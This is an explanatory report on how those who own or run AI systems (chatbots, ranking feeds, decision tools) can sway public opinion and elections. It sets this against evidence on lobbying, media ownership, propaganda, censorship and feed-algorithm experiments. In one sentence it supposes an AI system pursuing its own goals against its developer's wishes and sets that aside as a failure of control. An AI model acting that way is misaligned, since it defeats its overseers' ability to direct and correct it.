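# Influence on society through control of AI systems

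## What does it mean to control an AI system?

Whoever owns, trains or runs a widely used AI system can influence the people who rely on it. A social media company can change which posts its users see first, and a chatbot company can change how its product answers a question about a candidate. Such a change may reach millions of people on the same day, most of them unaware of it. Interest in this influence centres on how it could affect elections, the flow of information and public institutions.

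A controller is a person, firm or state able to change how an AI system behaves for its other users. Influence is any change in what people believe, choose or can do that results from someone else's action, whether open or hidden. Neither word implies wrongdoing. A company that corrects the polling dates in its chatbot's answers exercises influence, and so does one that suppresses reports about its owner.

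### Three kinds of system

A ranking algorithm, or recommender system, is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or results each user sees. It is usually compared with the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows in order of time. Social media and video networks, where ranking is the norm, are now the most widely used way of getting news, according to the Reuters Institute (2026), an Oxford research centre, based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) puts the shares at 54% for social and video networks, 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own sites and apps. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) complains that information now moves through systems optimised mainly for engagement (clicks, replies, time spent)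 and only secondarily for accuracy.

A chatbot is a product that converses with users through a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) explains that every conversation starts with instructions the company has written in advance. The most recent products also fetch web pages that match the user's question and compose the answer from them. The AI summaries that now appear above many search results are similar products.

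Other systems give advice or make decisions inside organisations. They might score loan applications, pick tax returns for inspection or summarise documents for a minister, and the people affected may never use them. AI use has spread quickly in politics. *AI Use Among Political Consultants is Booming. Here's How* (Campaigns & Elections, 2026) reports that 83% of the 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants who answered a survey in March 2026 used AI at work at least once a week. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, from the same magazine, covers a poll of 68 campaign professionals, about two thirds of whom used it for research and news monitoring. A bias in those tools could affect a campaign's strategy even if no voter used a chatbot.

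### Where a controller can intervene

There are seven main points at which someone can change what these systems do. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Point of intervention | Who can change it | How fast | Would an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer; publishers, by withholding or licensing text | Months, with a new model | Rarely |
| Post-training | The developer, or a firm that adapts the model | Days to weeks | Through systematic tests, which seldom reveal the cause |
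| System prompt | The firm that operates the chatbot | Minutes | Only if answers shift sharply or the text becomes public |
| Sources retrieved | The operator, its search partner, publishers | Hours; contracts take longer | In part: citations are visible, omissions are not |
| Ranking weights | The platform | Minutes to days | Hardly ever from one account |
| Personalisation | The platform or operator; users, through settings | Continuously | With difficulty, since each user sees something different |
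| Access | Developer, operator or state | At once | Yes for a shutdown, less so for a weaker version |

Training data is the slowest of these. The developer chooses the text, but website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, and large publishers can sell licences. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate of $250 million over five years for the deal between OpenAI and News Corp. They also note that developers do not usually share full details of their training data. *Voters are using AI to fact check*, in the newsletter Anchor Change, observes that companies are settling publisher contracts, scraping policies and data licences without elections in mind, although these agreements help determine which voices reach people who ask civic questions. Choosing training data would be an imprecise way to favour one candidate, since dropping a newspaper shifts many answers slightly and unpredictably.

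Post-training, which follows the initial learning from text and shapes how a model answers, is easier to direct towards a particular result. Typically, people or other models rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the highly rated ones. Ratings that favour one party would give every product built on the model a slant, meaning that its output would consistently favour one political side or interest. Outsiders can look for a slant with paired prompts: they ask for the case for a policy, then the case against it, and compare the two answers. Anchor Change reports that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, tests its models with thousands of such pairs and has published the method so that others can repeat it. Such a test can show that a model has a slant on the topics covered, but not whether anyone intended it.

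The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives a chatbot and that users usually do not see. Editing it requires no retraining, and the new text can apply from the next conversation. Elon Musk's companies have changed the behaviour of their chatbot Grok this way more than once. Audits, which are systematic outside tests of what a system shows or says, may not reflect the public product, because researchers often send their questions through a programming interface where the prompt and safeguards may differ. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised this objection to an election study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the interface and the public product and found them similar.

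The sources a chatbot retrieves are easier to audit, because auditors can count the links. The States United Democracy Center, an American election group, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions and found that they directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time. Counting links does not show which sources the operator has excluded. Many users also do not regularly follow the links. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 9% of respondents in 27 markets used chatbots for news, and 4% said that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, which is a little under half of those users.

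#### A ranking example

Ranking weights need a small calculation. Suppose a platform predicts how many likes and replies each post would attract from 100 viewers, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and adds the results:

score = (like weight × predicted likes) + (reply weight × predicted replies)

All the numbers here are invented, and real systems use many more signals. The like weight stays at 1 throughout.

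| Post | Predicted likes | Predicted replies | Score, reply weight 1 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a village fair | 20 | 1 | 21 | 25 |
| News report on the council budget | 12 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Post accusing the council of lying | 5 | 8 | 13 | 45 |

With a reply weight of 1, the post about the fair ranks first and the accusation last. Raising only that weight to 5 reverses the order, and the accusation reaches the top once the weight passes about 2.1. Nobody has written a rule about politics or the council, and the engineer who changed the weight may only have wanted livelier conversations. A user who opens the app sees a more quarrelsome feed and cannot tell whether the company changed a setting or people in the town argued more that week. To find out, researchers have to compare many accounts or assign people to different feeds, as one experiment on X (formerly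 Twitter) did.

#### Personalisation and access

Personalisation means adapting output to the information a system has about the user. NPR reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and made identical requests to five chatbots. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After a few more prompts, Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT gave the liberal and the conservative lists that matched their declared politics. A product that draws on earlier conversations could do this without the user declaring their politics again. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University, whom NPR interviewed for *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, advises voters to keep their preferences out of the question and to use incognito mode. But an auditor who uses a fresh account sees only the output given to users about whom the system has no information.

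Controlling access to an AI system means deciding who can use it, which version they get, and which questions they can use it for. By March 2026, Google had introduced its AI search summaries in every market the Reuters Institute surveyed except France, and it withholds them for some searches on breaking news. Anyone can notice that these summaries are missing, but it would be much harder to detect a company quietly giving certain customers a more capable model.

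### Who counts as a controller

Many people influence what AI systems say without controlling them. Political campaigns write web pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area whose race chatbots did not recognise. He posted a profile on the election website Ballotpedia and got profiles for his opponents too, so that the site would list the contest. Jordan Haines, whose organisation helps candidates with such problems, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over the answers. But they have less power than a controller, because rivals could supply the same kind of material and the chatbot's operator could stop drawing on Ballotpedia at any time. An ordinary user has even less power, since a prompt changes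 only that user's own conversation.

AI systems sometimes behave in ways that nobody intended. NPR reports that in October 2026, 13.9% of the chatbot answers that Innovating for the Public Good collected on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Such mistakes can mislead voters. They also make deliberate slant harder to identify, because a difference between two products is poor evidence that either owner wanted it. An AI system could also pursue its own goals against its developer's wishes, but that would be a failure of control, and the concern here is systems that do what their controllers want.

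An AI system often has more than one controller. The European Union's AI Act calls a body a "provider" whether it develops a system itself or has one developed and puts it on the market under its own name. Sadeddine and colleagues separate the two roles, because a company can buy a model from its developer and offer it to its own customers. Such a company can typically write its own system prompt and choose its own sources, but it inherits the developer's training data, which it often cannot inspect. The developer may not know what instructions the company has added.

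States influence AI systems as regulators and as buyers. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic an "unacceptable risk" to national security after a dispute over the use of AI in classified systems, according to Campaigns & Elections. A government can pressure a developer or stop using its products, but while it uses a model, it is still exposed to the developer's choices. When a system is found to favor one side, investigators therefore have to establish at which layer the bias arose before they can say who is responsible.

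### Exposure, acceptance and the size of an effect

Changing an AI system's output can change a person's mind only if the output reaches that person (exposure) and the person believes it (acceptance). Suppose that 8% of voters ask a chatbot about an election and that a slant in its answers changes the vote of 5% of those who ask. The slant then changes 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004 of all votes, or 4 in every 1,000, which matters only in a close race.

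A method that is good at getting people to accept a message may be bad at exposing them to it. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports persuasion researchers' caution that conversational AI is most persuasive when people engage at length with arguments full of information, which few may be willing to do outside an experiment. Ranked feeds are roughly the opposite, with enormous exposure but very little argument in any one post.

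Researchers report the effects in two units. A percentage point (pp) is a difference between two percentages. If support for a candidate goes from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 pp, which is also a 10% increase relative to where it started. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers spread around their average, and it lets researchers compare questions that use different scales. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have an SD of 25, an effect of 0.1 SD is a shift of 2.5 points. If the answers also follow a bell curve, this shift would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. For a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, the SD is 50 pp, so 4 pp equals 0.08 SD. Effects in both units are averages, so a shift of 2.5 points could mean that everyone moved slightly or that one person in ten moved by 25 points.

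### How many people ask chatbots about news and elections

Exposure is the easier step to measure, but published figures still vary widely, partly because of wording. In August 2025, 2% of American adults said they got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. The share who get news from chatbots is therefore 9% if it includes only those who answered "often" or "sometimes", and 25% if it also includes "rarely". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that by February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots for some purpose and 13% for news. Across the markets that the Reuters Institute covers, 10% of people used chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called them their main source. Weekly use for news was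 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) gives the low estimate of AI use for the American midterm elections of November 2026. In mid-October, 8% of 5,273 adults said they were asking chatbots for election information. The high estimate comes from a study by the National Conference on Citizenship, working with researchers from the Carter Center. Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية* reports that 40% of the Americans in that study had used AI for at least one election task and that 25% had used it to learn about candidates, up from 14% two weeks earlier. That 11-point rise suggests either that use surged late in the campaign or that the measure is unstable.

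Two other polls gave figures between these, though some of the difference comes from counting different groups. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) found in May that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. WXYZ's *Some young Michigan voters are turning to AI for political research* cites 20%, but as a share of AI users. If about half of adults use AI, that is 10% of adults, close to Pew's figure. Asking about politics in general gives a share above even the high estimate. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves as many as 44% who do so at least occasionally.

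British figures show the same sensitivity. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a survey of 2,499 adults taken just after the July 2024 general election. It puts the share who get political information from chatbots at 9% or 13%, depending on the question. Two years later, *How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026) put the share at 20.3%, but its sample probably overrepresents chatbot users, since 93% of respondents had used one.

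Far fewer people let a chatbot help them choose how to vote, and estimates of their share vary less. In Pew's October survey, 40% of those who asked about the election wanted suggestions on how to vote, or about 3% of all adults. Yousefi and colleagues found 4.5% in Britain. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) found 7% before the 2026 Scottish Parliament election, and 13% among people aged 16 to 24. None of these figures counts people who only read the AI summary above their search results. Gottfried and colleagues report that 60% of US adults say they read these summaries, so AI-written answers have a much larger audience than chatbots do.

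## How do firms and states influence society without AI?

Firms and governments influenced what people know and how they vote long before AI. They lobby officials, fund election campaigns, own newspapers and television channels, spread propaganda and censor critics. Economists and political scientists have measured the effects of several of these methods, and their results provide a baseline for judging how much difference control of an AI system could make.

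### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbyists try to change decisions by meeting legislators and officials, giving them data and suggesting wording for bills. This costs a firm little more than salaries, and a single clause in a tax law can repay that many times over. But lobbyists can't vote on a bill, so they need legislators to accept their argument and find a majority for it, while rival firms, unions and campaign groups lobby the same people.

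Donors to election campaigns try to reach voters by paying for adverts, letters, phone calls and visits from canvassers. American law limits how much one person can give to a candidate, but not how much a person or company can give to a super PAC, a committee that campaigns independently of the candidates.

Most campaign contact does not change anyone's choice of candidate. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments and found an average effect of zero in general elections. They then ran nine more with Working America, a labour organisation, and again found an average effect of zero. These nine experiments provided ten times as much statistical evidence on personal contact as all earlier studies together.

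Kalla and Broockman (2017) found two rare exceptions in which campaigns persuaded voters. Contact long before election day persuaded some people when the effect was measured immediately, but the effect faded. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, they give the example of a state where Working America ran early experiments to find such voters. It gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have by relying on polls, past experience and intuition.

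Money can still win votes by getting supporters to the polls. DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* collects earlier experiments in which visits and phone calls reached people who would otherwise have stayed at home, and got between 4% and 26% of them to vote. Donors may also hope that the winner will listen to them later, which experiments on voters cannot measure.

AI companies use these methods as other industries do, and the methods do not require control of an AI system. The companies employ lobbyists, and before the 2026 American midterm elections they and their investors funded committees on opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of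 OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both figures date from before the main campaign, so they are not election totals. Elon Musk, who controls X and Grok, also spent money on the 2026 elections.

### Ownership of news media

The owner of a newspaper or channel appoints its editors, sets its budget and can decide which subjects it covers. Owning an outlet costs far more than lobbying, because the owner has to buy or build it and then keep its audience. The owner also needs journalists to produce the coverage, advertisers or subscribers to pay for it, and someone to distribute it.

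Fox News, the conservative American channel that Rupert Murdoch launched in October 1996, depended heavily on cable companies to reach viewers. Their systems had room for a limited number of channels, so Fox had to persuade each company to add it, often in place of another channel. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband offered Fox News in 32.5% of the towns it served, while Adelphia, which had reached an agreement later, offered it in 7.5%.

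Because of these separate agreements, neighbouring towns got the channel in different years, which DellaVigna and Kaplan used as a natural experiment. They compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns across 28 states. It rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News. Towns that later got the channel had not been moving towards the Republicans before it existed, which makes it less likely that Fox simply expanded into towns where conservatism was already growing. About 35% of households could receive the channel in 2000. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated its effect at around 200,000 votes nationwide, a small share of the total, but judged it likely to have decided that very close election.

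An effect on a whole town includes everyone who never watched. To estimate the effect on viewers, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated a persuasion rate, the share of the audience not already voting Republican that the channel convinced to do so:

persuasion rate = 1.024 × (change in Republican vote share ÷ change in share of people watching)

The factor 1.024 is a correction based on turnout and the Democratic share of the vote. In a comparison of towns within the same congressional district, the vote changed by 0.42 percentage points and the audience by 12.7 percentage points, which gives a rate of 3.4%. Comparing towns within the same county gives 8.3%. Both rates count anyone who remembered watching Fox News in the past week as part of the audience. If only people who recorded at least half an hour in a viewing diary are counted, the rates are 11.6% and 28.3%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore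 about how many people were exposed.

The study also misclassified nearly 40% of the places it listed as lacking Fox News on cable in 2000, according to *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017). With better data, the same method gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 percentage points, about half the original size.

Martin and Yurukoglu also tested the effect using channel numbers. People watch a channel more if it has a low number on the cable box, and Fox News's number in each town depended largely on when the local system happened to add it. Where a lower number led people to watch 2.5 more minutes a week, the Republican vote share among those viewers rose by 0.3 percentage points. Satellite subscribers in the same places saw a single national list of channels, and their viewing did not follow the local cable number. This suggests that cable companies had not given Fox a better position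 where people already liked it. The same test for MSNBC, a rival channel that became more liberal after 2006, found no clear effect.

They then built a model of how people choose channels, change their views and vote. The table gives its estimates in percentage points of the presidential vote. Each "possible swing" is the gap between the result if the owner did everything possible to help the Republicans and the result if the owner did the same for the Democrats.

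| Election | Republican votes due to Fox News on cable | Possible swing, Fox News alone | Possible swing, one owner of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 | 1.26 | 4.65 |
| 2004 | 3.59 | 9.55 | 21.23 |
| 2008 | 6.34 | 15.68 | 28.93 |

The estimates grow because Fox News's audience roughly doubled, its slant increased and its influence on regular viewers accumulated. These estimates are much less certain than the result from channel numbers. For 2000, the model implies that Fox News converted 58% of its initially Democratic viewers, twice the highest rate in DellaVigna and Kaplan. The possible swings also assume an owner who cares only about votes. Still, the last column is a reason to expect that influence depends on both how many outlets one person controls and how slanted each one is.

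#### Berlusconi's television

An owner can also gain politically from non-political programmes. Silvio Berlusconi built the Italian network Mediaset in the early 1980s, and until 1991 it broadcast soap operas, cartoons, sport and quiz shows but no news. He founded the party Forza Italia in December 1993 and became prime minister the following year. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) compares municipalities that could receive Mediaset by 1985 with similar ones that got it later.

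To separate the effect of television from other local differences, Durante and colleagues used the 1,710 transmitters that Mediaset was running in 1985. A computer model estimated how strong the signal was in each municipality and how strong it would have been without hills in the way. Two neighbouring towns could be equally far from a transmitter but receive different signals because one was behind a ridge. In 1994, Forza Italia did about 1 percentage point better in places that had received Mediaset early, and some advantage remained until the 2008 election. The advantage was close to 10 percentage points among people who had first received the channels before the age of 10 or after 55, the groups that watched the most television. The final version of the study, published in 2019, reached the same main conclusions.

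The effect probably arose differently in the two age groups. People who had early access as children scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and took less interest in politics, and Forza Italia was popular among voters with these traits. In 2013 the areas with early access leaned towards a different populist party, the Five Star Movement, so Berlusconi was not the only politician to benefit. Older viewers had become attached to Mediaset and kept watching when it introduced news programmes that favoured Berlusconi. *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Angelucci and De Sio, 2023), a later Italian study, also supports a lasting effect on values. Berlusconi said he had no plans to enter politics before 1992, so much of this influence was an unintended result of owning the network.

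### State propaganda

A government can broadcast its message openly through state media or disguise it as the opinion of ordinary citizens. The Chinese government does the latter on a very large scale through online commentators, known as the "50c party" after a rumour that they earn 50 Chinese cents a post.

*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) studies emails leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. The emails contained 43,757 posts that their writers had reported to the office as their work. More than 200 government agencies, including the tax and sports bureaus, wrote 99.3% of them. The researchers found no sign that the writers received extra pay or that software wrote the posts. Civil servants seem to have written them as part of their jobs, so the main resource used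 was their time.

Almost none of the posts argued with critics of the government. About 80% were what the researchers call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. They came in bursts, often when officials feared protest. On the day of deadly riots in Xinjiang in 2013, the district reported within hours producing hundreds of posts, many about economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". King and colleagues infer that the aim was to change the subject.

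They estimated a national total of 448 million posts a year, which depends on several assumptions. They first estimated 154,216 posts a year in Zhanggong, or 0.53 per internet user, from the number of suspicious accounts they had found outside the leak. They then assumed similar rates in the rest of the province and of China. If the total is right, the government fabricated about one in 178 posts on commercial social media.

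King and colleagues checked whether they could recognise such accounts elsewhere by privately asking the owners if they had experience in "public opinion guidance", the official term for the work. Of the owners they suspected, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of the known commentators in Zhanggong and 19% of a random comparison group. This is good evidence that the operation extended well beyond one district. It does not show that the operation worked, and King and colleagues say they could not measure how much the posts distracted anyone.

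### Censorship

Censorship changes opinion by limiting what people see. In China, the Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, including nine of the world's 20 most visited news sites at the time of the experiment described below. Domestic media mostly censor themselves, because publishing forbidden material could ruin them, and social media companies filter keywords and delete posts. The state therefore relies on editors and companies for much of its censorship. It also usually tolerates software that gets around the firewall, because many businesses need it.

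In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months to test what happens when people can get around censorship. Some students were already paying for circumvention software. The researchers randomly chose most of the others to receive a free subscription worth $25 a month. Nearly half of the students who received only the subscription never used it, and fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

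Other students also received four months of encouragement. They first got newsletters about blocked news sites, then four quizzes that paid $2.50 each for answers they could find on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. The time they spent reading that site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of these newly exposed students paid to keep their access.

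Their opinions changed too. Chen and Yang ranked all the students by their knowledge, beliefs and attitudes. Students ranked higher if they knew more about censored events and were more critical of the government. The median student with both access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. SCCEI reports that trust in the government was 21.3% lower among exposed students than among the others. The exposed students said they were more likely to go abroad for graduate school, but no more likely to protest.

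Little of this spread to other people. If one student had read about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In a simulation by Chen and Yang, censorship survived even when many more citizens got free access, because few looked for political news. The experiment's participants were students in one city, at a prime age for learning new habits, so it is a weak guide to how older or less educated people would respond.

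### Why slanted television has more effect than a campaign visit

The gap between these results is wider than it first appears. The zero effect for campaign contact is an average across people whom campaigns tried to reach, while the Fox News effect of less than 1 percentage point is an average across whole towns where most people did not watch the channel. The effect among viewers was several times larger. No single experiment has compared the two methods, but the studies suggest three reasons for the difference.

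One difference is duration. A canvasser talks to a voter for a few minutes. In Martin and Yurukoglu's data, average viewing of Fox News was about an hour a week, or roughly 200 hours between presidential elections. Kalla and Broockman found that when campaigns persuade voters early, the effect wears off. A channel, however, repeats its message every day, and the effect of Fox News had not shrunk by 2004.

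People also trust canvassers and media outlets differently. Voters know that a canvasser wants their vote, but they choose a television channel themselves, often for reasons unrelated to politics, as Mediaset's older viewers did before it broadcast news. The students in Beijing came to trust foreign news sites more after a few months of using them.

The third reason is competition. By the last weeks of a general election, most American voters know which party they prefer and have heard from both sides, so they learn little from another leaflet. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. Mediaset had only one large competitor, the state broadcaster. The Chinese students had heard almost no other account of the events they read about.

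One randomised experiment fits this explanation poorly. DellaVigna and Kaplan describe how Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan gave people near Washington free subscriptions to either the liberal *Washington Post* or the conservative *Washington Times* before a 2005 election for governor. The *Post* persuaded about 11% of those who could be persuaded to vote Democratic. But readers of the *Times* also became slightly more Democratic, although that change could have been chance. Reading more news may have mattered as much as the newspaper's slant.

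### What usually limits this influence

Rival voices are the most obvious limit on this influence. A party can answer an opponent's advert, and viewers who dislike one channel can watch another. Regulators sometimes protect this competition. When the cable company Comcast merged with NBC Universal, the owner of MSNBC, American regulators required it to place independent news channels close to its own in the channel list. Governments can also weaken competition. In October 1984 prosecutors in Turin and Rome demanded that Mediaset's transmitters be switched off, because the constitutional court had ruled against its way of broadcasting nationally. The government of Bettino Craxi, a political ally of Mediaset's owner, Silvio Berlusconi, issued an emergency decree that let the network keep broadcasting, and within two years its signal reached 87% of the population.

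People can more easily discount a message, or organise against it, when the influence is visible. Anyone can watch a channel or read a newspaper, and American donors must disclose many of their gifts. But knowing about a slant does not cancel its effect. Fox News had a conservative reputation by 2000, and it still won votes for the Republicans in 2004. Hidden influence is harder to counter. Chinese social media users often accused each other of belonging to the 50c party, usually because of an argument, but the real commentators hardly argued at all.

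Owners who need an audience can lose viewers by slanting their coverage, which limits how far they can go. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that by 2008 a more centrist Fox News would have added about 35 minutes of viewing a week to its average of about 60. They do not conclude that its owner gave up profit to win votes, since advertisers and cable companies may pay more for a distinctive channel. In their model, moving even further to the right would have reduced the channel's influence, because too many of the people it might have persuaded would have stopped watching.

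Ordinary influence depends on many people, some of whom can refuse to take part. A cable company can decline to carry a channel, a journalist can resign, and a legislator can ignore a donor. An insider can make a secret operation public, although nobody knows who leaked the Zhanggong emails. How often people refuse depends on what they would lose by refusing. Zhanggong's commentators opened an average of 7.7 new social media accounts a month, but they opened 156 in February 2014, when Xi Jinping told officials to get better at guiding opinion online.

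## Do social media ranking algorithms change political opinions?

A social media company can reorder what millions of people see without the cooperation of journalists, cable companies or legislators. Until recently, researchers had little evidence that doing so changes anyone's politics. The largest experiment, which outside academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, found no effect on political attitudes. A later experiment on X did find an effect, and its results suggest why the earlier study may have missed it.

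### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X offers its users a "For you" feed, which a ranking algorithm assembles, and a chronological "Following" feed. Because users can choose between them, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) were able to run an experiment without the company's cooperation, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% the chronological one.

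The study was in effect two experiments. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those they moved to the algorithmic feed with those they left where they were, which gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. The same comparison among people who had been on the algorithmic feed gives the effect of switching it off. The table shows how often each group gave each of three answers at the end of the study.

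| Answer | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

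Switching the algorithm on raised the three figures by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points. Switching it off changed none of them by more than about 1 point, which could easily be chance. The three groups that used the algorithm shortly before or during the study gave similar answers, and only the people who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. This is consistent with the algorithm having already changed its regular users before the study began, but doesn't prove it, because people had chosen their original feeds and may have differed in other ways.

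Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index by 0.12 SD in the conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. That is somewhat less than the shift Chen and Yang found among students in Beijing who were given access to uncensored news and encouraged to read it. But the algorithm did not change which party people identified with, or their hostility towards the opposing party (affective polarisation). *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from Roland Hodler's university, St. Gallen, suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks an experiment like this lasts.

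The evidence for an effect comes entirely from the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and from 1.8 to 13.0 points for views of Zelensky. The finding of no effect from switching the algorithm off is more precise and cannot be explained by a small sample, since 3,759 people began on the algorithmic feed.

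A better reason for doubt is that people who choose a chronological feed may be unusual. They were slightly older than users of the algorithmic feed, more often had a college degree (63% against 56%) and more often used X for serious news. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other, the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off remained. But they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, that might affect both a person's choice of feed and their reaction to new content. Most users of the chronological feed had also probably seen the algorithmic feed before, since people get the chronological feed only by choosing it.

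Republicans and independents seem to account for the change in opinion, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample was too small to test this reliably, and only 21% of participants were Republicans. Still, the pattern would be consistent with the algorithm mostly strengthening views people are already inclined to hold.

### Why the effect may outlast the algorithm

To find out what the algorithm changed, the researchers offered participants extra money to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model then labelled the posts by political leaning and account type.

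| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The largest political change was that posts from news organisations appeared less than half as often in the algorithmic feed as in the chronological feed, while posts from entertainers and activists appeared more often. Conservative content increased more than liberal content, though liberal posts remained almost twice as common in this mostly Democratic-leaning sample. The posts the algorithm selected were also more popular, with an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

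At the end of the study, 11.7% of participants who had switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for conservative activists, and there was no similar increase for liberal accounts. This part of the study is smaller still, because only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed.

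Suppose someone discovers an activist who posts about immigration through the algorithmic feed and follows the account. If this person later returns to the chronological feed, which shows everyone they follow, they will still see the activist's posts until they unfollow the account. Gauthier and colleagues checked this by examining what each participant's chronological feed contained, or would have contained, after the seven weeks. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had not, an increase of 60%. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, since people kept the accounts they already followed.

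This would explain the asymmetry, but the order of events is uncertain. The researchers randomly assigned participants' feeds, but not the accounts they followed. Some participants may have become more conservative because of what they read, and only then followed conservative accounts. In that case, the new accounts would still help maintain the change, but would not have caused it.

### What the Meta experiments tested

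In the Meta study, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American presidential election. Princeton SPIA, the public affairs school where Andrew Guess works, reports in *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) that about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part. Meta could reject a research design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

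People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. In a companion experiment, they removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Those users saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but their political opinions stayed the same.

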